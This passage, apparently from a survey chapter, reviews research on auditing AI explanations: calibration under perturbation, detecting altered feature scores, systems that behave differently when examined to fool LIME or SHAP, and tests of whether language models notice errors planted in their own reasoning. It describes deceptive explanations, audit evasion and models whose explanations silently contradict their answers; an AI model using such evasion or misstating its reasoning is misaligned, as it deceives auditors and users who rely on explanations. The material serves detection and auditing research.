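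The same amount of noise can also affect some tasks much more than others. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), typing errors in 20% of characters flipped 28% of a small model's answers on one test of logical inference, but at most 3% on descriptions of medical patients. The patient descriptions repeated important clues, so enough of them survived the errors. Across several tasks, the share of answers that flipped also fell with model size, from 16% at 0.8 billion parameters to 6% at 9 billion.

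### Confidence on changed inputs

Some tests use the model's probabilities instead of counting flips, but these probabilities can become unreliable when the input changes. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident.

Suppose the bank's model gives Ruth a 90% chance of approval, but 50% when a checker blanks out her job, a drop of 40 percentage points. If a well-calibrated model would have given 75% for the incomplete application, only 15 of those points reflect the effect of her job. The other 25 come from the model's poor handling of missing information.

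Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, studied this problem in models that classify images or tabular data. For tabular data, calibration generally worsened as they replaced more features with their average values. For images, the pattern varied, and one network was least reliable when only a small part of the image had changed.

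The type of change mattered too. For the image model ViT, the largest calibration error (0 is perfect) was 0.262 when the researchers replaced parts of the image with zeros, but 0.037 when they blurred them. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, similarly warn that the scores of feature explanations can depend on the replacement value, the regions chosen and the order of the changes.

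Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a model's confidence, divides the model's raw scores by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature makes the model less confident without changing which answer it ranks first. Fitting the temperature on unchanged inputs may not help with changed ones. For ViT with zeros, it increased the largest error from 0.262 to 0.306.

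Decker and colleagues instead fit a separate temperature for each range of perturbation sizes, which reduced ViT's largest error to 0.008. The resulting explanations also identified important features more accurately. On one electricity dataset, removing the three features the corrected explanations ranked highest and retraining the model increased its error by 33%, compared with 24% for the original explanations.

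By contrast, Yu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on the original French questions still improved calibration on the altered ones. They changed at most about a tenth of the words, while Decker and colleagues replaced as many as all of the features. One temperature may be enough for small changes to text but not for large deletions.

Temperature scaling doesn't change flip rates, because the model's first choice stays the same. It can change SHAP scores and other measures that use probabilities, including Matton and colleagues' measure of how much each concept affects an answer. Decker and colleagues did not test language models' written explanations, so their results don't show whether the same correction would improve those measures.

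## Detecting feature explanations that have been altered

A bank could correctly calculate the feature scores behind a refusal, notice that the applicant's postcode mattered a lot, and set the postcode's score to zero before showing her the explanation. Anyone with access to the model could find the change by recalculating the scores, but applicants and campaign groups usually have only the decisions and explanations that people received.

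*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020; published at a conference in 2022) is an early study of what such an outsider can detect. It considers two ways of altering scores. Omission sets the scores of chosen features to zero. Noise multiplies every score by a random factor, which could stop competitors from learning how the model works. The reported decision can also be false, as when a bank employee refuses a loan to someone she dislikes and blames the model.

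The researchers measure the size of an alteration by comparing the reported scores with the correct ones:

explanation fidelity = 1 − (distance between reported and correct scores ÷ length of the correct scores)

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared scores, and the distance between two sets of scores is the length of their differences. Ruth's correct scores are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for her job and guarantor. Hiding the guarantor's score gives a fidelity of 0.76, and hiding the income score gives 0.06. Doubling all three scores gives a fidelity of 0, although a reader would still see correctly which features mattered most.

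### What decisions and explanations can reveal

The study's first theorem is that some false decisions are undetectable without knowledge of the subject. Suppose an image classifier reports every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, with explanations to match. An honest classifier trained on data with the two labels swapped would give the same outputs, so no test of the outputs could tell the classifiers apart. Someone who knows what a cat looks like would immediately notice the wrong labels.

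Another kind of outside knowledge is a second record of the system's decisions, even one that contains errors. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) uses such a record to look for answers that a company falsified to make its system seem fair. The method detected 80% of cases in which the false answers were scattered at random across the protected group, but only 57% of cases in which the company shifted the system's scores, even though shifting the scores required more false answers.

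The second theorem is about omission. Suppose two applications differ only in the postcode, and the bank approves one and refuses the other. If both explanations give it a score of zero, the bank has hidden the postcode's influence, because nothing else could have changed the decision.

This proof assumes that a score of zero means the decision doesn't depend on the feature. Some methods measure only how sensitive the model is to tiny changes in a feature, so they can correctly give zero to a feature even if larger changes would affect the decision. A checker therefore needs to know what the scores measure before treating such a pair as evidence of omission.

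The pair also has to exist in the data, or the checker has to create it. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) measured how often creating one works. They trained neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers, then took 50 customers and replaced each one's sensitive features with the values of the other 49. Replacing sex and marital status, which are a single feature in the data, changed 0.27% of decisions, and replacing foreigner status changed 2.27%. Replacing these two together with age and employment changed 4.25%, but a pair that differs in four features doesn't show which one mattered.

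At these rates, a tester would need about 110 attempts for a 99% chance of finding at least one revealing pair when all four features change, and about 1,700 when only sex and marital status change. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, but those figures correspond to a 99.9% chance. Some of their replacements left the value unchanged, so a tester who always changed it would need fewer attempts. Setting a random feature to a random value produced a revealing pair more often, in 8.09% of attempts, but the company might recognise these profiles as artificial.

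### Comparing the scores with those of similar models

Someone who can't find a revealing pair can instead check whether an honest model that makes the same decisions would plausibly have the reported scores. Schneider and colleagues designed two tests for this that don't need examples of altered explanations, but both require a trusted explanation method and a good guess at the type of model that made the decisions.

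The first is called ConsistencyChecker:

1. Collect many inputs with their reported decisions and scores.
2. Train a set of comparison models to reproduce the reported decisions.
3. Use the trusted method to explain the reported decisions with each comparison model.
4. For each feature of each input, average the scores across the comparison models.
5. Calculate how far each comparison model's scores are from these averages, using the mean squared difference. Do the same for the reported scores.
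6. Flag the reported scores if their distance from the averages is unusual for an honest model.

In the experiments, the comparison models were 35 neural networks that varied in size, number of layers and amount of training data.

The second, UsefulnessChecker, tests whether the reported scores help to predict the decisions:

1. Train and explain the comparison models in the same way.
2. For each comparison model, train a new classifier to predict the decisions from the inputs and that model's scores.
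3. Train another classifier of the same design on the inputs and the reported scores.
4. Test all the classifiers on cases that they haven't seen.
5. Flag the reported scores if their classifier's accuracy is unusual.

A classifier can do well on this test by using the input and ignoring the scores. If a film review contains the word "dreadful", for example, the classifier can predict that the review is negative without using a score. The researchers reduced this problem by multiplying the classifier's internal representation of each word by the word's score.

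Both checkers identify unusual models using an estimate of how much honest models vary. The published formula for this estimate appears to be wrong, because it divides by the number of models outside the square root instead of inside. With 35 models, this makes the estimate about six times too small. If honest models' distances follow a normal distribution, a checker using this formula with a 5% cut-off would flag more than three-quarters of honest models. The experiments may have used the correct formula, but anyone applying the method would need to use the ordinary standard deviation instead of the published formula.

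### Why small alterations are hard to detect

Honest models that make the same decisions can still have different feature scores, and a small alteration can be lost among these differences. To see why, let *a* be the correct score for one feature and *m* the average score among the comparison models. Noise changes the reported score to (1 + U)a, where U is equally likely to be any number between −k and k. The squared distance from the average is then:

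((1 + U)a − m)² = (a − m)² + 2Ua(a − m) + U²a²

The average of U is 0, so the middle term disappears on average. The average of U² is k²/3, which gives:

expected squared distance = (a − m)² + a²k²/3

The first term is the normal difference between this model and the others, and the second is the effect of the alteration. The alteration is hard to detect when the first term is much larger than the second across all features and inputs.

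Suppose the correct score is 0.5 and the average is 0.4. The normal squared difference is 0.01. Here is what different amounts of noise would add:

| Noise (k) | Range of the reported score | Added to the squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.0008 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.013 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.053 |

Whether an alteration can be detected depends on how much the honest models' distances differ from each other. If those distances range from 0.008 to 0.012, an extra 0.0008 could easily go unnoticed, but an extra 0.053 would stand out. The added distance grows with the square of k, so noise eight times as strong adds 64 times as much.

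By the same reasoning, omitting one important feature is easier to detect than omitting several minor ones with the same total score. If a feature's correct score equals the average, m, setting that score to zero adds m² to the squared distance. Hiding one feature with a score of 0.4 therefore adds 0.16, while hiding two features with scores of 0.2 each adds only 0.08.

Feature explanations can vary substantially between models even when nobody has altered them. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks in groups of 100, changing only random aspects of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Networks with nearly the same accuracy could make the same prediction but differ in which features had the highest scores. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally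 caused the most disagreement. A checker whose comparison models all had the same starting weights could therefore underestimate normal variation and flag a system whose explanations had not been altered.

Schneider and colleagues found that altered explanations were easier to detect when the comparison models shared a design and differed only in their training data. But if the bank's model has a different design from theirs, its unaltered scores may look unusual, as can happen when one model is tree-based and the others are linear.

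### How well the detectors worked

Schneider and colleagues tested their detectors on neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative and scientific abstracts by field. They used a method called GradCAM to score each word's influence on the decision, then altered some of these scores.

The unsupervised checkers mostly missed weak noise, improved quickly around a threshold, and detected strong noise reliably. On the film reviews, they reliably detected every altered model at k = 0.8, where noise could shrink a score to a fifth of its correct value or nearly double it. Below that level, they missed at least the hardest case. Detection on the abstracts required somewhat stronger noise, probably because the abstracts were harder to classify and their scores varied more.

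ConsistencyChecker detected omissions much better than UsefulnessChecker and reliably caught even small ones. This makes sense because a classifier may still predict the decision from the remaining words when a few scores are missing.

The researchers also trained supervised detectors on examples labelled as honest or deceptive. The detectors received the text, each word's score and the reported decision. For very small alterations, their accuracy was rarely above 60%, where guessing would give 50%. For alterations above a threshold size, it exceeded 90% for every kind of deception tested. Accuracy fell when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some training examples, but it often stayed above guessing even with 32% of the labels wrong.

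A larger detector usually did better than a simpler one, except when the system reported a false decision with a genuine explanation for that decision. With weak noise, the detectors did little better than guessing even on their own training examples, so more training on the same data might not have helped. The detectors were trained and tested on the same kinds of deception, so they could be less accurate on new kinds.

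People had trouble with a related task. The researchers recruited 200 participants online and kept 140, excluding those who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer. Each participant saw 25 film reviews, each with the system's classification and the words supporting it highlighted. In some cases, the system had reported the opposite of its real classification and highlighted words that seemed to justify the false one. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the classification was correct.

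The average rating was 3.74 for true classifications and 3.58 for false ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), which Schneider and colleagues take as evidence that people can detect deception collectively. However, the p-value may be too low if the test treated each person's 25 answers as independent. The difference is also too small to give one reader much help in judging a single explanation. Participants could read the reviews themselves, so the high rating for false classifications suggests that many of them trusted the highlighted words or read carelessly. The study didn't test whether people notice altered scores when the classification is true.

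### Checking whether a system behaves differently under examination

Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, note that there are fewer defences against manipulated explanations than against manipulated predictions. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents one such defence, KNN-CAD, designed for auditors who can query a system but can't see inside it. It counters systems that behave differently under examination than in ordinary use.

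LIME and SHAP work by making altered copies of a real case and recording the system's decisions on them. KNN-CAD checks whether these decisions fit the system's decisions on similar real cases:

1. Collect realistic cases and the system's decisions on them, and set some aside for comparison.
2. Have LIME or SHAP generate altered cases, and record the system's decisions on these too.
3. For each altered case and each case set aside, find the most similar of the remaining real cases.
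4. Score how well the decision fits those neighbours.
5. Flag the system if the altered cases fit much worse than the real ones.

The score in step 4 is:

score = d(other) ÷ [d(other) + d(same)]

Here d(same) and d(other) are the typical distances to neighbours with the same decision and with the other decision. Suppose the system approves an application whose approved neighbours are at a distance of 1 and whose refused neighbours are at a distance of 3. The score is 3/4. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 1/4 and the approval would look suspicious. One odd decision is weak evidence, so KNN-CAD compares the distribution of scores for altered cases with the distribution for real cases. The gap between the two distributions is roughly the difference between their average scores.

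Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on three datasets. The dishonest systems were simple rules that based real decisions on one sensitive feature, such as race or gender. Two of the tasks had two dishonest versions each. Here are the gaps, where a larger one is more suspicious:

| Task | LIME, honest | LIME, dishonest | SHAP, honest | SHAP, dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
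| Credit risk | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Violent crime rate | 0.09 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 catches every dishonest system without flagging an honest one, but for LIME the threshold has to be between 0.11 and 0.12. The researchers found these ranges from the results, whereas a real auditor would have to choose a threshold in advance. An auditor who had seen only the reoffending task might reasonably choose 0.2 for LIME, but would then miss the dishonest systems in the other two tasks. LIME is harder to protect because its altered cases are less realistic, so even an honest system may treat them differently from real cases.

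The auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation, by discarding altered cases with suspiciously low scores, generating replacements, and calculating the explanation again. On the reoffending task, the repaired explanation showed that race was an important feature. In one test with LIME, the repair improved how well the explanations ranked the features that the system really used, raising the measure from 0.10 to 0.31, the same as for the honest system.

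Other defences change how LIME or SHAP generates cases. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes several, including one that draws SHAP's cases from the neighbourhood of the case being explained.

KNN-CAD needs realistic cases, which can be expensive to collect, although on the reoffending data a tenth of them worked almost as well as the full set. Its results became stable only with more than about 1,000 altered cases, and a company may charge for that many queries or become suspicious of them. Carmichael and Scheirer didn't test systems that are deceptive only some of the time, which would produce fewer odd decisions and so probably a smaller gap.

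### When an auditor needs access to the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that an auditor who has only the decisions and explanations for a random sample of cases may need that sample to be enormous. They study explanations that give a simple rule and a region where it applies. For instance, a bank might say that it approves applicants whose incomes and debts fall in certain ranges. To check this, the auditor needs other applicants within those ranges. If only 1 in 10,000 applicants falls within them, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none.

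In the hardest situations, the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of cases in the smallest region. Regions can become extremely small as the number of features, d, increases. In one constructed example, a linear rule that is wrong for less than a sixth of the cases in its region can cover at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of all cases. That is about 1 in 20,000 with 10 features and 1 in 1.2 billion with 20.

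This does not contradict the successful tests by Schneider and colleagues. The proof shows that every auditing method has some combination of model and explanations that it will probably misjudge without enough data. Schneider and colleagues reduced this problem for their checkers by assuming that the hidden model resembled their comparison models. The proof also doesn't cover SHAP scores, which don't come with a rule or a region.

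Both groups conclude that auditors need more access to the model to calculate the explanation themselves. A company may refuse such access to protect its intellectual property. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a way to verify LIME explanations without it. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each decision, it supplies a proof that this model made the decision and that the scores are a valid LIME explanation of it.

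If the bank set the postcode's score to zero after running LIME, it could not supply a valid proof for the altered scores. But a valid proof doesn't show that LIME's explanation is good. A model that behaves differently under examination could still make LIME produce misleading scores, and the bank could prove that it had calculated them correctly.

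## Whether models notice flaws in their own reasoning

The checks described so far rely on a person, a program or a second model to find the flaw, but a language model might also catch flaws in its own reasoning, either while writing it or when asked afterwards. Suppose the reasoning about Ruth's loan contains the sentence "Ruth has no steady job", although her application form lists one. The model might correct the error by relying on the form and approving the loan, report it by saying that something is wrong, or locate it by pointing to that sentence.

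A model can do one of these without the others. If it approves the loan without comment, the decision is right, but the explanation still contains a false statement that counts against approval.

### Recovering from an inserted error

Editing a model's reasoning can show whether its answer depends on the text, but it can also show whether the model recovers from a mistake. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested this with mathematics problems:

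1. The model writes the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of a solution.
2. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, inserts one error that would lead to a wrong answer, such as a changed number or operator.
3. The original model continues from the altered text as if it had written all of it.
4. Llama 3.1 405B checks the final answer and ignores any errors in the reasoning.

Here is the share of correct answers with and without the inserted error:

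| Model | School problems, no error | School problems, error inserted | Competition problems, no error | Competition problems, error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
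| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Only R1 recovered almost every time. Llama and Qwen 2.5 also recovered fairly often, although they, unlike R1 and QwQ, had not been trained to reason at length. QwQ's recovery depended on which model had written the beginning. On school problems, its success rate fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when Llama 3.1 405B had written the first 100 tokens. Silver and colleagues suspect that QwQ's self-checking depends on a familiar writing style.

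Some recoveries were explicit. In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the inserted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 continued, "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate", and got the right total. In another problem, it used a wrong number of flats per floor until it calculated that 67.5 flats were occupied, then went back to the problem and corrected the number per floor.

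In other cases, the model recovered without mentioning the error. One problem involves cartons that each hold 15 servings of ice cream. The researchers edited the solution to say 20, but Nemo divided by 15 and gave the right answer, leaving an explanation with two different carton sizes. The success rates include recoveries like this one, so they don't measure how often a model alerted the reader to an error.

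Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separate the silent recoveries from the explicit ones. They altered one step in reasoning that had led Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer, cut off everything after that step, and had the model continue:

| Questions | Right answer, error not mentioned | Error explicitly corrected | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
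| Exam questions (MMLU) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is more dependable than the other two. When Jia and Mu gave the judge four different sets of instructions, the share of recoveries it labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators, who rarely disagreed, read many of the supposedly explicit corrections as silent, so the figures in the middle column are probably too high.

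The results for school mathematics seem to conflict with the earlier ones. Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer about 96% of the time, while the larger Gemma 2 27B did so only 12.1% of the time in the other experiment. Differences between the errors probably explain most of this gap. Llama 3.1 405B chose errors that would spoil later steps and often recalculated the results to match. Jia and Mu changed a single number or operator, sometimes three-quarters of the way through, and used only problems that the model had already solved. A model's recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type of error.

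Models that reason before giving a separate final answer can recover even after their reasoning has reached a wrong answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of three small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. In one case, the reasoning ended with $20 because of the inserted error 3 + 4 = 6, but the model gave the correct final answer, $18. The models gave a correct final answer after incorrect reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases on school problems, and corrected the reasoning itself in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected its reasoning more often, in 42.7% of cases on school problems and 81.9% on competition problems.

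When a model silently recovers from an error in this way, its explanation supports a different answer from the one it gave. The recovery helps users who care only about the answer, but not those who rely on the explanation.

### The same error in the user's message

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't apply what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these possibilities by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. The measure is:

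blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is the model's ÷ success rate when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error appears in its own response instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error, but 28% of the time when the error is in its own response, has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models that weren't trained to reason at length was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that could take the test, had a blind spot of 41.4%. These models could often correct an error made by the user but not the same error in text presented as their own, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain their failures.

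Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The median response in the usual collections of example conversations contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while the medians in two collections written by reasoning models were 30 and 170 such words.

Adding "Wait" to a model's reasoning helps less when the model's output already includes expressions of doubt. Von Recum and colleagues changed the chains of thought of nine reasoning models and added "Wait" after the changes. Adding the word usually raised the share of logic problems that the models reliably solved by only a few percentage points. Without it, the models' output already included expressions of doubt soon after most changes, even some harmless ones. After one correct step written by another model, for example, a model wrote "Wait, actually, that's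 correct" and continued.

### Errors that nobody inserted

An inserted error may be easier to catch than one the model made itself. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since the errors they inserted came from another model and may have looked out of place. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same models saw these errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

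Phan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Without inserted errors, the reasoning of their four models reached a wrong conclusion on 4% to 18% of school problems. The final answer was right in only about 5% to 11% of those cases. But this comparison isn't entirely fair, because models make most of their own errors on problems that are hard for them.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. Four small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4, solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after every step. Claude Opus 5.5 then found the first wrong step in each flawed solution, without seeing the stated confidence.

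At that step, the models' average confidence was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Theron also measured how well confidence separated the steps before the first error from the first error and everything after it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The four scores were between 0.500 and 0.561. Llama's confidence that its solution was still on track fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of first errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable steps in sound solutions, which makes the drop a weaker warning sign than the first figure alone suggests.

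Theron then changed the stated confidence at the wrong step. When it was set to 10% instead of 95%, the share of solutions that the models went on to correct was 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher. But when the low figure followed a correct step, success rates fell by up to 22.8 points because the models abandoned good reasoning. Prompting a model to doubt itself, whether with a number or with "Wait", is therefore much more useful if something else has already found the error.

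A model's internal activity may contain information that its stated confidence doesn't. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from internal activity whether a model's reasoning was correct. The classifier scored 0.95 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. The models rated their own confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when their reasoning was wrong and 4.87 when it was correct.

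Yuan and colleagues interpret this as the model internally detecting its own errors. But their classifier already scored 0.79 after the first step, when many of the errors had probably not happened yet, so it may partly be detecting that a question is difficult for the model. The researchers also tried four ways of using the signal to fix the errors, and all four failed.

### Asking whether someone changed the reasoning

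Recovery tests don't ask the model anything. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, asked directly. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking on difficult science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. The study used six changes:

- inserting an irrelevant step
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the reasoning
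- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing all the reasoning
- replacing the reasoning with another model's reasoning about the same question

To test detection, the researchers left half of the chains of thought unmodified. They told the model that someone might have changed its reasoning and asked it to answer "yes" or "no". Accuracy was mostly near or modestly above chance (50%). Even when the second half of the reasoning was missing, most results on the science and general knowledge questions were not significantly better than guessing. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance. They also did no better, and sometimes worse, when they had to watch for changes while still reasoning.

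The unmodified half matters because a model may tend to answer "yes" whatever it sees. Here is an invented example with 100 modified and 100 unmodified chains of thought:

| | "Yes" on modified | "Yes" on unmodified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Model B | 60 | 10 | 75% |

If the test contained only modified reasoning, model A would appear to detect 90% of changes and model B only 60%. The unmodified cases show that model A can't distinguish modified from unmodified reasoning, because it reports changes about equally often in both.

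Comparison with unmodified cases can't show that a model detects a change if the change itself makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this in *Detecting the Disturbance* when they altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B instead of its text. The model's accuracy at detecting some alterations was 97.3% after adjusting for its normal preference for "no". But the same alterations pushed it towards "yes" by almost the same amount when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the apparent detection was only a general tendency to agree.

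A control question with a known answer exposes this problem, and asking the model to locate the alteration avoids it. When Hahami and colleagues instead asked which of ten sentences they had altered, the model was right 88% of the time in the best of the settings they tested, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell to chance when the alteration came later in the model's processing.

### Finding the place

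To test whether models could locate a change in their reasoning, Napa and colleagues changed one step in every chain of thought, told the model what kind of change they had made, and asked where it was. On general knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% (GPT-OSS) to 89.5% (Qwen3) of cases, but a paraphrased or deleted step in only a few per cent of cases.

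The inserted step was a sentence about the Amazon rainforest, which stands out in a chemistry problem. To see how much this mattered, the researchers repeated the yes-or-no test with a sentence that was relevant to the question but didn't follow from the reasoning. Accuracy fell well below 50%. If half of those cases were also unmodified, the models must have flagged unmodified reasoning more often than modified reasoning.

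This low accuracy is the most worrying result for detecting logical flaws, because most of the other changes don't introduce any. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a model that overlooks one hasn't missed a contradiction. Reasoning swapped in from another model may be sound, and an argument can remain valid after someone deletes a redundant step or adds an irrelevant fact about rainforests. The study mainly measures whether models recognise tampering, which is a different skill from recognising bad reasoning.

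Some of the successful detections involved a flaw. Qwen3 pointed out a contradiction in replacement reasoning that showed a physical theory was not renormalisable, which was option D, but ended with option C, which said that it was. Kimi located a deleted step because the reasoning discussed options A to I in order but skipped H.

Models can be much better at locating real errors. Von Recum and colleagues asked several models to find the first wrong step in flawed chains of thought from the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset. GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest of Napa and colleagues' four models at locating the rainforest sentence, found between 50.7% and 92.0% of these errors, depending on the type of problem. OpenAI's o3 found 64.3% to 92.0%, compared with 17.1% to 62.3% for the older GPT-4. However, the models were asked to find a mistake, and the reasoning was not their own.

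On MMLU-Pro, the models in Napa and colleagues' detection test were about as good at detecting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This suggests that they used general signs of something odd, not special knowledge of how they reason. The finding doesn't contradict Tsui's results, because Tsui measured whether models corrected an error without being asked, while Napa and colleagues told the models to look for changes in both conditions.

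The format of the reasoning may matter more. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The researchers used the correct answers to tell the models which of their solutions contained an error, and the models had to identify the first bad step. They did this more accurately when the reasoning was split into numbered steps, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction, than when it was continuous text. Larger models were more precise. The test measures how well models locate an error they have been told about, not whether they notice it themselves.

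### Reactions that nobody asked for

Another way to avoid the problem with yes-or-no questions is to alter a model's answer while the model is writing it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) did this with 19 open models from families such as Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Whenever a model wrote "the", it was replaced with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. Three of the tested models then judged the answers, including their own, by majority vote.

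The share of answers that remarked on the odd word ranged from 1% for Phi-4 and one version of Gemma 4 to 46% for Qwen2.5-14B and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Most answers became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word, but 12% to 48% still contained the correct answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B produced "canoeberra" and then added, "Wait, I mean Canberra".

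Fewer than 0.1% of the answers said that one word had replaced another. Models usually described the odd word as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Cetoli treats these as false accounts, but a model that has only the text can't easily distinguish a substitution from its own mistake. The share of answers that remarked on the odd word is a better measure of error recognition.

After the substitutions, the words that came next were less predictable to every model than in a normal answer. The size of this drop in predictability did not match how often the models commented on the substituted word. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest drop but commented in only 13% of answers. A drop would be expected in any language model after a nonsensical word, so it doesn't show that the model could have reported the problem.

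A misplaced noun is not a flaw in an argument either. These tests also don't cover most of the strongest closed models, because developers rarely let outsiders edit an unfinished response or its hidden reasoning.

### Judging wrong reasons that the model wrote itself

Testing whether a model notices flaws in its own reasoning can be done with ordinary prompts alone, so it is possible even with closed models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models this way, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model first answered questions correctly but gave deliberately wrong reasons. The prompt's example explains that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. In a separate prompt, the same model was then shown the text and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the text combined a correct answer with incorrect reasoning.

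Mancoridis and Hitzig report agreement between the two stages on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.58, meaning the models answered "yes" 79% of the time. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Gemini 3 Pro 0.90, Claude Opus 4.5 0.33, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.24 and GPT-5 −0.05. When the task was to give incomplete reasons instead of wrong ones, the average was −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

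These scores are not detection rates, because the expected answer was always "yes" and a model that agreed with everything would have scored 1.00. Not all the models did that, or they would have scored just as well on incomplete reasons, but Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated a tendency to agree from consistent judgment. A fairer test would also ask the question about texts with sound reasons and count how often the model wrongly said "yes".

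A low score is ambiguous as well. GPT-5 may have failed to recognise bad reasoning, or it may have written good reasoning despite the instruction and then judged it correctly. Someone would have to check the texts independently to find out which.

Across 12 tests of this general kind, models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the medical mistakes in a set confirmed by doctors, even after the researchers accounted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, agreement on a medical concept did not predict how many of these mistakes it made about that concept.

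## Measuring detectors on known and unknown flaws

A detector can catch nearly every flaw in one test and miss most of them in another. The result depends partly on whether the flaws are planted or natural, and partly on whether the detector has seen their type before. Suppose a bank trains a detector on explanations in which someone has swapped a fact, such as "no steady job" for "a steady job". The bank could then test it on four kinds of flaw:

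| | Type the detector has seen | Type the detector has not seen |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted flaw** | The tester swaps another fact. A good result shows that the detector learned what its training covered. | The tester deletes a step. A good result shows that the detector learned more than the pattern in its training examples. |
| **Natural flaw** | The bank's model misreads a form and states a wrong fact. A good result shows that the detector recognises familiar errors as models really make them. | The bank's model argues in a circle, which nobody had prepared for. A good result is the best evidence that the detector will work in practice. |

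Results on natural flaws are less certain, because the people who label them may overlook some. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes benchmarks of both kinds. For PRMBench, a language model altered solutions to create particular types of error, and people checked the results. BIG-Bench Mistake, the dataset that von Recum and colleagues used, contains natural errors.

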